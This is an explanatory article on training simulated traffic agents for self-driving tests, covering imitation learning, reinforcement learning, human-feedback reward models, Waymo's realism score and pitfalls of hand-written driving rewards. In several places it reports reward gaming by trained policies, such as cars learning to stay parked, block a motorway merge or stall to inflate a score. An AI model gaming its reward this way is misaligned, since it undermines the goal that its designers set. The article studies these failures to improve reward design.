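# Training simulated traffic agents with human feedback: how expert judgements change the reward function

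## What simulated traffic agents are and how they are trained

Simulated traffic agents are the computer-controlled cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a driving simulator. Their main use is testing self-driving software, which drives one car while the agents make up the traffic around it. Such tests are cheap and fast, and nobody gets hurt when a new version of the software makes a mistake. But the results are of little use unless the agents behave roughly as people do on real roads. Nobody has written a complete set of rules for that behaviour, so researchers increasingly train agents instead, using recordings of real traffic, trial and error against a numerical reward, or the judgements of people who watch the agents drive. Training on people's judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

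### Replayed cars and rule-based cars

In one example, a car is coming down a slip road to join a motorway. A lorry in the nearest lane is slightly ahead of it, and the self-driving car under test follows the lorry at some distance. The merging driver has to find a speed that fits the gap between the lorry and the self-driving car, and move over before the slip road ends.

The easiest way to fill this scene is to replay a driving log, a recording of how real road users moved. Suppose that in the log the car behind the lorry slowed down and the merging car went in ahead of it. In the simulation, a new version of the software drives the car behind the lorry and holds its speed. The replayed car still changes lane at the recorded moment, even though the gap is gone, and hits the test car in the side. Engineers learn very little from that crash, since a real driver would have braked or waited.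 Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed cars make real drivers look far more aggressive than they are, because the replayed cars cannot leave their recorded path.

Rule-based cars react to the traffic around them. The best-known rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, computes a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the car in front and how quickly that gap is closing. Montali and colleagues call such cars overly accommodating. The cars brake for whoever appears in front of them, so driving software that barges into gaps faces no consequences in simulation. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) describe the resulting movement as rigid. They say the rules reproduce the flow and density of traffic well enough but miss the finer habits of human drivers.

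Rule-based traffic simulators are still useful. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) tested SUMO, a long-established open-source rule-based simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, on real road layouts for 60 seconds at a time. Its cars stayed on the road and avoided collisions more reliably than those in the learned simulators tested, whose small errors accumulated over the minute. For long simulations, rule-based traffic may therefore be the better choice because it is more stable, even though it is more rigid and less lifelike.

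### The merging scene as a learning problem

To train an agent, one first has to say what it observes, what it can do and what counts as doing well.

The *state* is the situation at one moment. In the merging scene, it consists of the position, heading and speed of every road user over the last second or so, along with a map of the lanes. The *action* is what an agent does next. In Zhang and colleagues' work, it is an acceleration and a steering angle. Many newer models instead pick from a fixed list of short movements, much as a language model picks its next word. The *policy* is the rule or network that chooses the action from the state. It usually produces probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance of speeding up to go in ahead of the test car and a 30 percent chance of slowing down to go in behind it.

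The simulator moves every car according to its action, and the policy then chooses again from the new state. A *rollout* is one complete run from a starting point. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark that the self-driving company Waymo launched in 2023, a rollout lasts eight seconds and has 80 steps. The policy draws its actions at random from its probabilities, so two rollouts from the same start can end differently, with the merging car ahead of the test car in one and behind it in the other.

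This arrangement is a *closed loop* because each agent's actions affect the situation it faces next. If the merging car drifts towards the barrier at second two, it has to steer back from there at second three. In an open loop, the model predicts from recorded states or outputs all eight seconds at once, so it never has to recover from its own earlier errors.

A *reward function* gives behaviour a number, which training tries to make as large as possible. A very simple one for the merge gives −1 at any step with a collision and 0 otherwise. The total for a rollout is

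R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count.

All the agents act at once, up to 128 of them in a Waymo scene, so if the merging car and the lorry touch, it is hard to tell whose action was to blame. Zhang and colleagues control every agent with a single network but train each one on its own reward. They accept that this may miss some knock-on effects between agents because it makes it much simpler to trace a penalty back to the action that caused it.

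### Three ways to train the policy

*Imitation learning* trains the policy to reproduce the actions in driving logs. For each recorded moment, training adjusts the network to make the human's next action more probable. Data is plentiful (the Waymo Open Motion Dataset alone has about 487,000 training scenes) and nobody has to design a reward. In closed loop, however, errors can compound. If a small error puts the merging car half a metre nearer the barrier than any recorded driver, the policy has no example to follow, and its next error is likely to be bigger. Montali and colleagues saw something similar in a prediction model trained only in open loop. Its realism score fell by 41 percent when it replanned ten times a second instead of twice, and so used its own output as input more often. Newer methods reduce the problem by letting the policy drive during training and teaching it to return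 towards the log. Even then, *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) points out that the training objective contains no explicit term for collisions or for leaving the road.

*Plain reinforcement learning* uses no human examples. The policy drives, a hand-written reward function scores the rollout, and the training program makes the actions that led to high scores more probable. The policy trains in closed loop from the start, and it can practise on invented emergencies that were never recorded. But it learns only what somebody thought to put in the reward. When Zhang and colleagues penalised only collisions and off-road driving, their motorway agents learned to avoid both by slowing down in a way that the human drivers in the logs did not.

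*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* keeps the trial and error but replaces the hand-written reward. People watch rollouts and judge them, often by saying which of two merges from the same start is better or more realistic. The researchers then fit a *reward model*, a function that gives higher scores to the rollouts people preferred, and train the policy to score well on it. They usually also penalise the policy for moving far from the *reference model*, which is the policy before this round of training, typically learned by imitation. This is useful because people can often see that a merge looks wrong without being able to write the formula for a right one. TrafficRLHF, a 2024 system by Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues, applies this method to simulated traffic.

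### Measuring the result

The *collision rate* is the share of agents, or of scenes, in which a simulated road user hits something. Definitions differ, so figures from two studies may not be comparable. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes a version that counts collisions between any two simulated agents but leaves out the car under test. The *off-road rate* is the equivalent measure for agents that leave the drivable surface. Neither rate can establish realism by itself, because a simulator in which every car stayed parked would score zero on both.

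*Distance from the logged path* is the gap, in metres, between where an agent went and where the real driver was at the same moment. Researchers average it over the whole rollout or take it at the end. With many rollouts per scene, they may report the mean over all of them, the figure for the closest one, or both, as *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) does. This measure can penalise reasonable driving. In the merging scene, if the real driver went in ahead of the test car, an agent that goes in neatly behind it has an error of many metres. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) add in *RLFTSim* that once an agent has left the logged path and got into a dangerous situation, an abrupt return to that path may not be the most realistic next move. In the 2023 Waymo contest, the winning entry strayed from the log by 3.9 metres on average,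 while a lower-ranked one strayed by 2.1.

The *realism score* is Waymo's answer to this problem. It measures how likely the recorded driving is under a model's rollouts. Only one future exists in the log for each scene, but a simulator can produce as many as one likes, so the evaluator asks for 32 rollouts per scene and checks whether the real one would look at home among them. It does so feature by feature. The original nine features cover:

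- motion: speed, acceleration, and the same two quantities for turning
- other road users: distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether the agent collided
- the map: distance to the road edge, and whether the agent left the road

According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, the 2025 version also checks for running red lights.

For each agent and feature, the evaluator sorts the simulated values into a histogram, finds the share of them that fall in the same bin as each logged value, and takes the geometric mean of those shares. For example, four rollouts of five steps each would give 20 simulated speeds for the merging car, to be compared with five logged speeds.

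| Speed (m/s) | Logged speeds in bin | Model A: share of simulated speeds | Model B: share of simulated speeds | Exact copy of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20–22 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 22–24 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 24–26 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Likelihood** | | **0.30** | **0.24** | **0.35** |

Model A gets (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4)^(1/5) ≈ 0.30, and model B, whose car drives slowly, gets 0.24. A single logged speed of 25 m/s would have made model B's result zero, because its bin for that speed is empty. To prevent this, the evaluator first adds 0.1 to the count in every bin, which in this example would give the empty bin a likelihood of about 0.005.

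In the last column, a perfect copy of the log gets only 0.35, the highest score that any spread of speeds over these bins can get, because the histogram pools all time steps. A policy gets credit for driving at the right speeds over the eight seconds in any order, so a merging car that brakes and then accelerates can get the same speed score as one that accelerates and then brakes. (Waymo's web page describes a histogram at each step, but the paper by Montali and colleagues describes pooling.) Collisions and road departures are each scored as a single yes or no per rollout, and a copied log can reach 1 on both.

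The final score is a weighted average over features, agents and scenes. In the 2023 version, agents that moved at random scored 0.155, cars that kept their last speed and heading 0.287, the winning entry 0.645 and a copy of the log 0.722. These scores are not comparable with those from later years. Under the 2025 weights, the 2023 winner scores 0.747, by Ahmadi and colleagues' calculation, and the best models score between 0.78 and 0.79. Waymo is holding no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. Some methods, including RLFTSim, train on the score itself.

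### Realistic driving and good driving

A realism score measures how closely an agent's driving matches that of the people in the logs, not how well it drives. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares an imitation-trained model with agents trained by reinforcement learning among copies of themselves. The imitation model scored higher on realism, at 0.755 against 0.725 for the better of the two self-play versions, but it collided more and completed fewer of its drives.

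Cornelisse's blog post *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* uses an extreme case to show the limits of the score. She took the real trajectories from 5,000 Waymo scenes and set every collision and off-road marker to "no", to represent a driver identical to the humans except that it never collides or leaves the road. It scored 0.72, close to the bottom of the leaderboard and far below an unaltered copy of the trajectories. The penalty is large partly because collisions and road departures make up half the score in the version she analysed, and partly because 4.2 percent of the logged trajectories were marked as containing a collision and 16.3 percent an off-road event. She regards the collisions as almost certainly labelling errors, because the recordings show ordinary driving. She would take safety out of the score and treat it as a hard requirement.

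Montali and colleagues warn against removing every collision from simulated traffic, because some real drivers are distracted and self-driving software needs to encounter them. Their position is closer to Cornelisse's than it looks, since they also say that the Waymo data has few examples of rare, dangerous driving. If Cornelisse is right about the labels, agents lose points for failing to reproduce crashes that never happened, while real human mistakes have little effect on the score.

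However, a test should include drivers' mistakes. Suppose the merging driver looks up late, moves over without enough room and forces the test car to brake hard. This is poor driving, but it is realistic. A person comparing that rollout with a tidy merge may well choose differently depending on whether they are asked which car drove better or which rollout looks more like real traffic.

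## Hand-written reward functions and how they go wrong

A hand-written driving reward is usually a sum. The designer lists the things that matter in a drive, writes a formula for each, and multiplies each formula by a weight. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort these things into four groups, so that the reward at each step is

r = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × traffic rules

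Most research on hand-written reward functions for driving concerns the self-driving car, not the traffic around it. But traffic agents trained by plain reinforcement learning use many of the same reward terms, so their reward functions have the same mistakes.

### Terms and weights

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which is the same for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers scale the penalty with the square of the speed, or add a smaller one whenever the time to collision drops below a threshold. Progress terms often reward speed or distance covered, so a car can earn reward while driving away from its destination unless the formula measures distance along the route. Comfort terms penalise harsh acceleration or steering, and a few also penalise hard braking, even though a merging car may need to brake hard.

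The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, gives an idea of the weights. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here d is the distance travelled along the route in metres, v is speed in km/h, c is collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1, and s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the opposite lane. The symbol Δ means the change since the last step. Wrecking the car lowers the reward by only 0.00002, which the car offsets by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre along the route. The main deterrent is that a crash ends the drive, so the car gets no reward for the rest of the route.

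The opposite mistake is to reward only the absence of crashes. *DriveMind* (2025) compares several driving rewards, including a baseline whose only term is a collision penalty. The best strategy under that reward is often to stay parked. Another baseline does reward driving, but its safety penalties are so large that the car drives smoothly but far too cautiously. Zhang and colleagues' motorway agents had a milder form of the same problem, slowing down to stay safe.

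Choosing weights between these extremes is hard because the terms have no common unit. Nobody knows how many metres of progress should offset a jolt to the passengers. The length of the drive matters too, since some terms count once and others at every step. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a crash and 0.1 for each step of waiting, with ten steps a second. If a parked lorry blocks the lane, waiting behind it for more than ten seconds adds up to a larger penalty than driving into it.

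Even good weights may suit only one situation. A small penalty for changing lanes can stop cars from weaving on a motorway, but it also penalises a merging car that has to change lanes before the slip road ends. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed reward functions and found none that adapted to the driving context.

### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving, and studied ten of them in detail. They devised eight checks that anyone can apply to a reward function. In their view, failing any of the first four reveals a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning sign.

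The first check is for unsafe *reward shaping*. Shaping means rewarding the car for behaviour that the designer thinks will lead to good driving, as well as for good results. It speeds up learning because the car gets feedback long before it arrives, but the designer can be wrong about which behaviour helps. Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly used shaping, for example by rewarding cars for staying in the middle of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. Methods exist for adding shaping rewards without changing which policy is best, but none of the eight closely studied papers with shaping mentioned such a guarantee or separated the shaping rewards from the true goal.

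The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. People would prefer the parked car without hesitation. Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. Knox and colleagues calculated that the CARLA reward gives the crash 501 points, almost all for the first 500 metres, and the parked car 0.

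The third check asks how much risk of a crash the reward makes worthwhile. Suppose a completed trip earns 20, a crash costs 10 and standing still earns 0. If p is the probability of a crash, the average result of setting out is

20(1 − p) − 10p = 20 − 30p

This equals 0 when p = 2/3. At any lower crash rate, driving scores better than staying parked, even if the policy crashes in almost two trips out of three. If the crashes happen halfway along a 10-kilometre route, two crashes and one completed trip cover 20 kilometres, or one collision every 10 kilometres.

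Small changes to the reward can make this worse:

- If standing still costs 5, perhaps as a penalty for running out of time, the break-even crash rate rises to five trips in six.
- If the car earns the 20 points gradually along the route, a crash halfway gives 10 − 10 = 0. Even a certain crash then scores no worse than staying parked, which is roughly how seven of the nine rewards came to fail the second check.

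The first version would need a crash penalty of 19,980 instead of 10 to lower the break-even point to one crash in a thousand trips.

The two rewards that passed the second check did badly on the third. One scored driving and parking equally at a collision every 0.11 kilometres, and the other at one every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the stricter reward would score driving above parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers. The calculations rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but the gap is so large that the estimates could be well off without changing the conclusion.

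An agent that has just started learning crashes constantly, so a realistic crash penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The second option is a temporary form of shaping.

The fourth check is whether a policy has learned to exploit a loophole in the reward, such as driving in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. The review found no example this blatant in published driving work, perhaps because researchers had already seen such behaviour and adjusted the reward until it stopped.

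The remaining checks concern how the designer put the reward together. A missing term can be a problem because training does not optimise the policy for anything the reward leaves out, such as passenger comfort. Overlapping terms can count the same harm twice, as when one penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills.

The seventh check is for trial and error, in which the designer trains a policy, dislikes the result, changes the reward weights and tries again. All eight research teams that described their process worked this way. Weights chosen like this may suit only one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of roads. The last check is whether the publication describes the whole problem, including the length of a time step and the events that end a drive. Only one of the ten papers did so thoroughly.

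### The car that would not merge

The review mostly examined formulas on paper. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested faulty rewards by training policies on them. One test was a motorway merge in a simulator built on SUMO. Most of the cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and the policy set the acceleration of the rest. It could observe the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars just ahead of and behind them.

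The researchers wanted a short average journey time with little acceleration. In the reward function, they replaced journey time with the average speed of all the cars, which sounds equivalent. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road and leave them there.

To see why this scored well, suppose that ten cars each have a kilometre to go, and that if one of them merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second. If that car stays on the slip road instead, the other nine can drive at 25 and finish ten seconds sooner, but it never finishes. The average speed still rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second.

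As the networks grew, the policy suddenly switched from merging to blocking, and journey times got sharply worse while the average speed went up. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition. Because of these transitions, tests on a small model may not show what a larger one will do with the same reward. Pan and colleagues gave clear labels to 23 policies trained on the average-speed reward and judged seven of them problematic.

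Network size is only a rough stand-in for ability, so the researchers also varied how precisely the policy could control a car's acceleration. Finer control left the faulty reward about the same and made the true result worse. They tested nine faulty rewards across traffic and three other settings, including a video game and a simulated epidemic. With more ability, the true result fell in five of the nine cases, four of them with a sudden switch.

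Checking whether a substitute reward correlates with the true goal does not reliably catch a bad substitute. The check would have worked in the merge test, where the two were negatively correlated. In most of the other cases the correlation was positive, yet some policies still did worse on the true goal as they did better on the substitute. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted policy. For the average-speed reward, one such detector correctly told bad policies from good ones about 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and another did so 71 percent of the time.

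### Driving rewards since 2022

The rewards that Knox and colleagues criticised date from 2020 or earlier, and the networks in the merge experiment were tiny by current standards, but weighted sums are still in use. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a weighted average of terms for speed, lane position and steering, and replaces it with −10 after an accident. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up distance, speed, a penalty for straying from the middle of the lane, and a final reward or penalty. Both still encourage the car to keep to the middle, which is a hint about how to drive rather than a result. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another term in use, a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked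 car would collect for as long as the simulation ran.

The biggest change is towards simpler rewards. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) began with the reward function of Roach, a widely used driving system trained in CARLA. This function rewards the car for matching an ideal speed, position and heading defined by a set of rules. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. Some policies learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red one. Most eventually stopped doing this, but they still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

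Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with one main quantity, the percentage of the route completed during each step:

reward = route completed × penalty factors − T

Each penalty factor is 1 unless the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit, which lowers it. A serious violation ends the drive. T is a small final penalty, equal to 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise. The car can earn at most 100 points, so it gets no extra points for waiting at a light or driving in circles.

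On a benchmark that scores driving from 0 to 100, a car trained with the simple reward scored 21 with the usual amount of experience per training update, and one trained with the Roach reward scored 34. With four times as much experience per update, the simple reward's score rose to 38, while the Roach reward's fell to 2 because the car had learned not to drive at all on many routes. Larger updates make it practical to train on far more data, and with 300 million samples the simple reward's score reached 64. A rule-based system that received extra information about the test scenarios scored 73.

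CaRL's reward closes the traffic-light loophole, but it appears to fail Knox and colleagues' second check. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that a policy early in training is not punished for setting off. They want a complete drive without violations to earn the highest possible score, and it does. However, this doesn't guarantee that imperfect drives are ranked correctly, which matters because real policies are imperfect.

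Reward functions with many terms are still used. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains two identical networks, one on a reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and the other on nearly all the terms of a nine-term sum. The coefficients in the longer reward range from 3 for a collision to 0.000025 for each time step.

Traffic agents can exploit a hand-written score even when they learn from recorded driving. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a model on Waymo logs and let users steer each agent towards more safety, smoother acceleration or a higher "speed" score. The "speed" score penalises movement, so slower cars score higher. An early version of the model raised this score about six times as much as the final version did, but 76 percent of the steered agents had stalled. In the final version, agents drove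 at 95 percent of the logged speed. Lu and colleagues therefore report the share of agents that stalled, the agents' speed relative to the logs and the off-road rate alongside the score.

Other researchers are looking for better ways to design or inspect rewards. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write reward functions for a racing game from text instructions. A second model, which can interpret images, compared the resulting drives, and people also gave feedback. The trained agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent. This method is still trial and error, though much faster, so the seventh check applies to it too. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) trained the same network on three different rewards and found that the reward affected which parts of the scene the network gave most weight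 to. Engineers could use these weights to see whether an agent is monitoring the right road users, although they do not always reliably explain why a network acts as it does.

### The case for writing the reward down

Knox and colleagues found that seven out of nine rewards scored a crash higher than staying parked. They worked this out from the formulas, some details from the authors and a few assumptions about each drive, without training a policy. Being able to check a reward this way is a strong argument for writing it by hand. An engineer can see that the collision weight is 0.00002 and object to it, and can change one term without touching the others. A reward model fitted to human judgements has no such terms to read. An engineer can still compare its scores for two drives, but it is harder to find out why one scored higher.

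Written rules can also be ranked by priority in a *rulebook*, which removes the need for weights. A car may then cross a lane marking to avoid a pedestrian, but no amount of comfort can make up for a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend this approach. People still have to agree on the order, but that is easier than agreeing whether the penalty for a collision should be 10 or 20,000.

Some rules can be enforced outside the reward. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) describes software that searches every state a car could reach in a mathematical model of the scene and keeps only the actions that never lead to a collision or take the car off the road. The policy then learns by trial and error among those actions, so this *safety shield* prevents it from learning to crash even if the reward's collision weight is badly chosen. However, the guarantee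 covers only the model, and in Gu's earlier experiments the computing time rose exponentially with the length of the drive.

For traffic agents, a shield makes most sense for blocking actions that no real car could perform, since tests still need agents to make some human mistakes. In an ordinary merge, where both cars stay on the road and nobody gets hurt, it is hard to write a formula for how long a driver hesitates or how small a gap she will accept when the lorry ahead starts to brake.

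## What experts are asked and how they answer

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, argue that people cannot reliably score a robot's behaviour. One rater's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, and the same rater may get more generous after watching a few crashes. To turn people's judgement of a merge into a reward, researchers therefore usually ask them to compare two rollouts. Both start from the same situation, so any difference between them comes from how the agents drove.

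### Comparisons, rankings and ratings

A comparison is easy to answer but carries little information. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) points out that a recording of someone driving contains an action for every time step, while a comparison contains one choice for the whole clip. Information can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

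| Question | Possible answers | Most information (bits) | Clips to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two merges is better? | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Which of these four is best? | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Put these four in order | 24 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Rate this one from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Which of these two is better, and which of seven features decided it? | 14 | 3.8 | 2 |

These are upper limits that assume raters never make mistakes. The rating gives the most information per clip in the table, up to 2.3 bits, but much of that is lost if people use the scale inconsistently. Ranking four clips gives six comparisons at once, but the rater has to remember four versions of the same traffic.

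One advantage of ratings over comparisons is that they can show that every option is bad. If both merges end in a crash, a comparison shows only which crash the rater prefers. In work on exoskeletons (motorised leg supports), Bıyık combined comparisons with rough quality labels and used the labels to avoid giving people uncomfortable ways of walking.

Raters can use a slider between two clips to show how strongly they prefer one. Suppose merge A leaves 10 metres more room than merge B, but B is 2 metres per second faster. If a rater only chooses between them, picking A shows that the extra room matters more to her than the extra speed. If she puts the slider barely on A's side, the two must be worth nearly the same to her, so a metre of room is worth about 0.2 metres per second. The slider position is much more informative than the choice alone, as long as she uses the slider consistently.

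Raters also need a way to abstain. Someone forced to choose between two almost identical merges will pick one at random, and the data will record a preference that doesn't exist. "About equal" and "I don't know" should be separate options, because "about equal" is evidence that the two clips deserve similar rewards, while "I don't know" may only mean that the rater couldn't see what happened.

### Asking for the reason

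Suppose a rater prefers a merge that leaves more room and is also slower and closer to the middle of the lane. Any of these differences could explain her choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, therefore also asked raters which feature was most responsible for their choice. Their reward function had seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance from the edge of the road.

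The researchers tested the method on ten students who had been driving for at least a year. Each student answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 that also asked for the deciding feature, and the researchers fitted a separate reward function to each set. The students then watched pairs of drives in ten new scenes, one drive from each reward function, and 74 percent of the time they chose the drive based on the questions that asked for a feature. Those questions take more work to answer, so the result does not show which kind provides more information per minute.

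The extra question seemed to make the comparisons more reliable. Basu and colleagues used a small pilot study to estimate how consistently people chose the clip that their own reward function scored higher. For two clips half a point apart on the fitted scale, the estimates imply that people chose the higher-scoring clip about 69 percent of the time in plain comparisons and 94 percent in the richer ones. However, some of the improvement may come from the choice of clips, because the program also picked easier pairs for the richer questions, with clips that differed in only a few features.

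Letting people skip the question about features helped too, at least in simulation. For one simulated user, the learning program ended up assigning a probability of 0.8 to reward functions close to the true one, compared with 0.6 when the user had to answer every time. But when the researchers also had the program predict which questions the user would skip, the probability fell to 0.23. They had expected an improvement, and suspect that the prediction interfered with how the program selected questions.

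The method works only if the features have names that people understand. For example, a merge may look wrong because the driver hesitates for half a second and then goes anyway, but a rater cannot pick "hesitation" if it isn't on the list.

### How the wording changes the answer

In one merge, a car pulls in a short distance ahead of the test car, which has to slow down slightly. In another, the merging car brakes almost to a stop and waits for a very large gap. Which merge is better depends on the question the experts are asked.

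| Question | Likely choice | Driving that the reward would encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Which looks more like real traffic? | The first | Ordinary gaps, with some braking by others |
| Which is safer? | Often the second | Very large gaps and low speeds |
| Which is closer to how you would drive? | Depends on the rater | The rater's own habits, or what she believes they are |
| Which car would you rather ride in? | Depends on the rater | A comfortable ride |

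Basu and colleagues report that, in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive like them but actually preferred one that drove more defensively. That preference makes sense for a passenger, but if it ended up in the reward function for traffic agents, the simulated traffic would be too accommodating, as it is in rule-based simulators.

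Published studies give participants different instructions. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, had people judge how realistic simulated traffic was compared with their own driving experience. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, told participants to aim for safe and efficient driving. Neither study showed people the same clips under different wordings, so we can't tell from them how much the wording affects the answers. Still, pooling their answers as if they measured the same thing would be a mistake.

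Even asking raters which of two clips is "more realistic" can remove rare behaviour from the simulation. Suppose one real merge in a hundred is careless. A rater who compares a careless merge with an ordinary one will probably call the ordinary one more realistic every time, because it is more typical. A policy trained on enough of these answers would stop merging carelessly altogether. Each answer is reasonable, but researchers cannot work out from such comparisons how often each kind of merge should happen.

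### Who answers, and what they can see

Few of the people in these studies were experts in the usual sense. Basu and colleagues recruited students, and Biyik and colleagues recruited ten people aged 18 to 53 who had never used the simulator. Tian and Goel's five participants relied on their personal driving experience. Any passenger can say which car they would like to ride in, but judging whether a merge is realistic takes experience of similar roads, since drivers in one city may accept gaps that would seem reckless in another. A driving instructor or crash investigator might notice dangers that other drivers miss, but may also give common habits low ratings because they are bad practice.

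People also disagree more about some aspects of driving than others. In one of Bıyık's experiments, participants had very similar preferences about speed and avoiding collisions, but their preferences varied widely on how closely a car should keep to the middle of its lane. Averaging their answers would produce a car that keeps moderately close to the middle, which may not match any participant's preference.

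Raters often watch simulated traffic from above, as rectangles moving over a map. From this view they can't feel a sharp brake, and speed is hard to judge. Indicators, brake lights and the direction in which a driver is looking are usually missing too. Raters can also see things that the driver could not. If the lorry in the merging scene hides a motorcycle from the merging driver, a rater who can see the motorcycle may call the merge reckless, even though a real driver would have done the same. A view from the driver's seat would help with this, but would make the rest of the traffic harder to judge.

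### How long it takes

Tian and Goel measured how long people take to judge whole traffic scenes. Their five participants ranked 500 pairs of simulations, with different numbers of road users in each scene. The last row of this table shows how long 150 comparisons would take, based on their averages.

| Road users in the scene | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per comparison (seconds) | 0.7 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 42.1 |
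| Time for 150 comparisons (minutes) | 2 | 12 | 25 | 74 | 105 |

A comparison took more than 40 seconds only in very crowded scenes. With ten road users, it took about five seconds.

Even these times may be too low. If the clips lasted eight seconds, as in the Waymo challenge, nobody could have watched a pair of them at normal speed in 0.7 seconds. The participants may have judged drawn paths or faster playback, or the timer may have started after they had watched the clips. Tian and Goel say they were short of time and that the study is not exhaustive. They do not report how often the participants agreed with each other, which matters as much as how quickly they answered.

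They estimate that one person would need about 633 days to label all the preference data in their main experiment, which used 16 comparisons per training scene. If the experiment covered all 487,000 scenes in the Waymo training set, it used about 7.8 million comparisons, and 633 days of labelling around the clock would allow about seven seconds for each. At eight hours a day, the work would take more than five years without a day off.

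A rater may also reject a crowded simulation of 80 road users because one car drove through a barrier, and her answer then lowers the score of the whole scene, including the 79 agents that behaved well. Researchers could highlight one car and ask only about it, which should be quicker, but the rater might then miss unrealistic reactions elsewhere in the traffic.

### Choosing which clips to show

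Expert answers are expensive, so researchers try to avoid questions whose answers would add nothing new. In *active querying*, a program uses the answers so far to work out which pair of clips would be most informative to ask about next.

Suppose the researchers have narrowed the reward function to two equally likely candidates. One mainly rewards leaving room for other cars, and the other mainly rewards speed. Raters choose the clip with the higher reward nine times out of ten. The information in an answer is the uncertainty about what the rater will say, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the researchers knew the right reward function.

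| Pair of merges | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty if the reward were known (bits) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roomy but slow, or tight but fast | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Roomy and fast, or tight and slow | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Two nearly identical merges | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first pair is worth showing to raters because the two candidate reward functions disagree about it. They agree about the second pair, so the raters' answer would not help choose between them. Raters would be guessing on the third pair no matter which candidate was right.

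An older selection method, volume removal, treats the first and third pairs as equally good because their answers are equally hard to predict. Bıyık found that this method often produced pairs that people could hardly tell apart. Participants found the questions easier when he selected them by how much information the answers would provide.

Finding good questions can take longer than answering them. In a simple driving simulator, Biyik and colleagues' program took 36 seconds on average to produce each question when it made them one at a time. Producing ten at once cut this to about three seconds per question, partly because the program chose from 500,000 ready-made pairs of clips instead of constructing new ones.

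When pairs are chosen in a batch, the ten most informative may be near copies of each other. One solution is to start with a larger group of informative pairs, find the two most alike, discard the less informative one, and repeat until ten are left.

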